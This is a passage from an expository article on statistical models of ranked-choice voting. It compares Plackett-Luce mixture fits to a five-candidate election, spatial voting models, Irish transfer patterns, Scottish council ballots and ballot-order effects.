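The electorate as a whole was almost evenly divided. The estimated shares of first places, averaged over the groups, were 26% for C, who won, 21% for D, 20% for E, 19% for A and 15% for B. The effective number of candidates was 4.8 out of a possible 5. A single urn with these shares would produce nearly random ballots, but the fitted mixtures contain many groups with clear preferences.

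The number of groups depends on the method used to choose it. BIC chose five. Two other criteria, which estimate a model's complexity from the uncertainty in its fit, chose ten. An infinite mixture developed by Caron and colleagues sorted the voters into 86 clusters. Mollica and Tardella preferred ten because the two criteria that chose it had done best in their simulations. On simulated sets of 1,000 ballots from four groups, the better of the two found the right number 81% of the time with few truncated ballots and 72% with many, compared with 66% and 55% for BIC. When BIC was wrong, it usually found too few groups. However, these simulations used data from true Plackett-Luce mixtures, and nobody knows whether the psychologists' ballots came from one.

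To check the ten-group model, Mollica and Tardella simulated new ballots from it and measured how often these departed from the model's expectations by more than the real ballots did. A proportion near one half indicates a good fit. The model seemed adequate, with proportions of 0.47 for first places and 0.58 for paired comparisons. But when they compared ballots of each length separately, both figures dropped below 0.0001. Voters who named one candidate, two, three or all of them had different preferences, which agrees with Marden's observation that ballot length was related to preferences in this election.

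They therefore fitted a separate mixture to the ballots of each length.

| Candidates ranked | Ballots | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5,141 | 1 |
| Two | 2,462 | 2 |
| Three | 2,108 | 3 |
| All | 5,738 | 7 |

These 13 groups passed the same checks. The increase from one group to seven may reflect the length of the ballots rather than greater diversity among people who rank everyone. Ballots with one name give only five proportions, which a single group fits exactly, so they can't reveal a second. There are 20 possible ballots with two names and 120 full rankings, so longer ballots can reveal more groups.

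The two analyses give almost identical average shares but divide the electorate differently. In the ten-group model, groups that favour C contain 30% of voters, compared with 56% in the separate fits. The ten-group model also has two groups, with 16% of voters, that favour B. None of the 13 groups in the separate fits favours B, the candidate least often ranked first on ballots of every length. The separate analysis seems more credible here because it fits the ballots of each length and the ten-group model does not. Putting voters with different ballot lengths into the same groups may have produced spurious factions.

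Researchers disagree about the number of groups even for the 5,738 full ballots. Mollica and Tardella found seven. Persi Diaconis in 1987 and Hal Stern in 1993 each identified three, and Jacques and Biernacki in 2014 found that a different ranking model scored best with ten groups but nearly as well with four. With only five candidates, there is also no general guarantee that the ballots determine a unique set of strengths for this many groups. Negahban and colleagues note that a mixture with enough Plackett-Luce groups can approximate any pattern of choices. The number of groups therefore partly measures how far the ballots depart from a single Plackett-Luce model, and we should be cautious about treating each group as a real faction.

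### Voters and candidates as points

If voters' opinions vary continuously, a model with any number of blocs is only an approximation, and more data will usually support more blocs. Spatial models, in which voters rank candidates by distance, don't use blocs.

Tideman and Plassmann (2012), in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, sought a model that reproduces real election results so they could estimate how often majority cycles and similar events happen. According to *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016), they compared 12 models with data from hundreds of elections, and only one, a spatial model, fitted well. The other 11 had terms for a candidate's general excellence and for random error but none for voters' positions. A single Plackett-Luce urn has the same structure, with strength as excellence and Gumbel noise as error. *Probabilistic Models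 of Profiles for Voting by Evaluation* (2024) also cites the spatial model's much greater accuracy as a reason to use a spatial model.

*Minimax is the best electoral system after all* offers the explanation that parties and primaries reduce thousands of possible candidates to a few, selecting mainly for excellence. The remaining candidates are all quite good, so they differ mostly in their political positions, and voters disagree about those. The argument is plausible for national elections with strong parties. It should apply less where candidates differ greatly in quality, and a single urn might fit those contests better.

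Part of the spatial model's advantage may also come from its flexibility. With three candidates, there are only five free proportions to fit. The Plackett-Luce model has two free parameters, while a two-dimensional spatial model with voters spread evenly in all directions around one centre has four. Three-candidate elections also provide little evidence about mixtures, because two Plackett-Luce blocs need five parameters, as many as there are free proportions.

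Plassmann and Tideman (2014), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, simulated elections with a model designed to match the distribution of actual results, and estimated how often 14 voting rules produce ties and nine kinds of paradox. Because the simulated elections resemble real ones, these estimates are more informative about practice than those from simulations that give every candidate the same strength.

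Spatial and Plackett-Luce models are compatible if each candidate's strength for a voter depends on the distance between them. In 1945, a single urn predicted that 62% of McCartan's transfers would go to O'Kelly. If the candidates stood on a line with Mac Eoin in the middle, and voters ranked without error, O'Kelly would have received none. The actual figure was 19%. If strength is instead one over the squared distance, a case Goyal and Sarmasarkar analysed, and a typical McCartan voter was twice as far from O'Kelly as from Mac Eoin, the odds would be 4 to 1 for Mac Eoin and O'Kelly would receive 20%. We chose these distances to fit the result, so the calculation does not test the explanation, but it shows that voters who each follow Luce's axiom could have produced the actual transfers.

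Gormley has also fitted a spatial model to the 1997 poll, and one or two dimensions were enough. Gormley and Murphy point out that this agrees with the small number of blocs they found.

### Ranked-choice ballots today

*Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) clusters the ballots from 1,070 Scottish council elections by how much they differ from one another, without assuming a model of how voters choose. Most wards fill three or four seats, and the number of candidates ranges from 3 to 14, most often 7.

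The paper examines one ward closely, Pentland Hills in Edinburgh in 2017, where 11,315 people voted on seven candidates. Only 1,431 voters ranked all seven, and 967 named just one. Fitting a model that assumes complete rankings would therefore mean guessing most of the lower preferences. Voters cast 1,238 different ballots out of 8,659 possible ones. If the candidates had been equally strong, the 1,431 complete ballots alone would probably have included about 1,250 different rankings, so the ballots are much more concentrated than equal strengths would produce. This alone doesn't favour the Plackett-Luce model, because voters who follow party lines would also produce many identical ballots.

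Election data may also not support a strict order of candidates. In *Bayesian Rank-Clustering*, Pearce and Erosheva propose a model for ranked-choice votes and similar data that allows for candidates whose ranks the data cannot distinguish. This is useful for weak candidates, whose estimated order often depends on few ballots.

Some voters may fill in ranked ballots in a geometric pattern instead of giving their sincere preferences. Atsusaka (2023), in *Causal Inference with Ranking Data*, found evidence of this in survey experiments during three American elections in 2022, the Oakland mayoral race and the Alaska House and Senate races. The order in which the ballot listed the candidates affected how people ranked them, in ways that earlier theories could not fully explain.

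A small number of such voters could distort the fit. If 10% of voters in our five-candidate example ranked the names from top to bottom, and the ballot listed them as E, D, C, B, A, that ranking would appear on 10% of ballots instead of 0.02%, and E's share of first places would rise from 6% to 16%. If election officials randomised the order of names for each voter, these voters' ballots would be spread evenly over all 120 rankings, and E's share would rise only to 8%. A mixture model could then collect these ballots in a bloc with equal strengths, like the one Gormley and Murphy found in their earlier analysis of the Irish poll.
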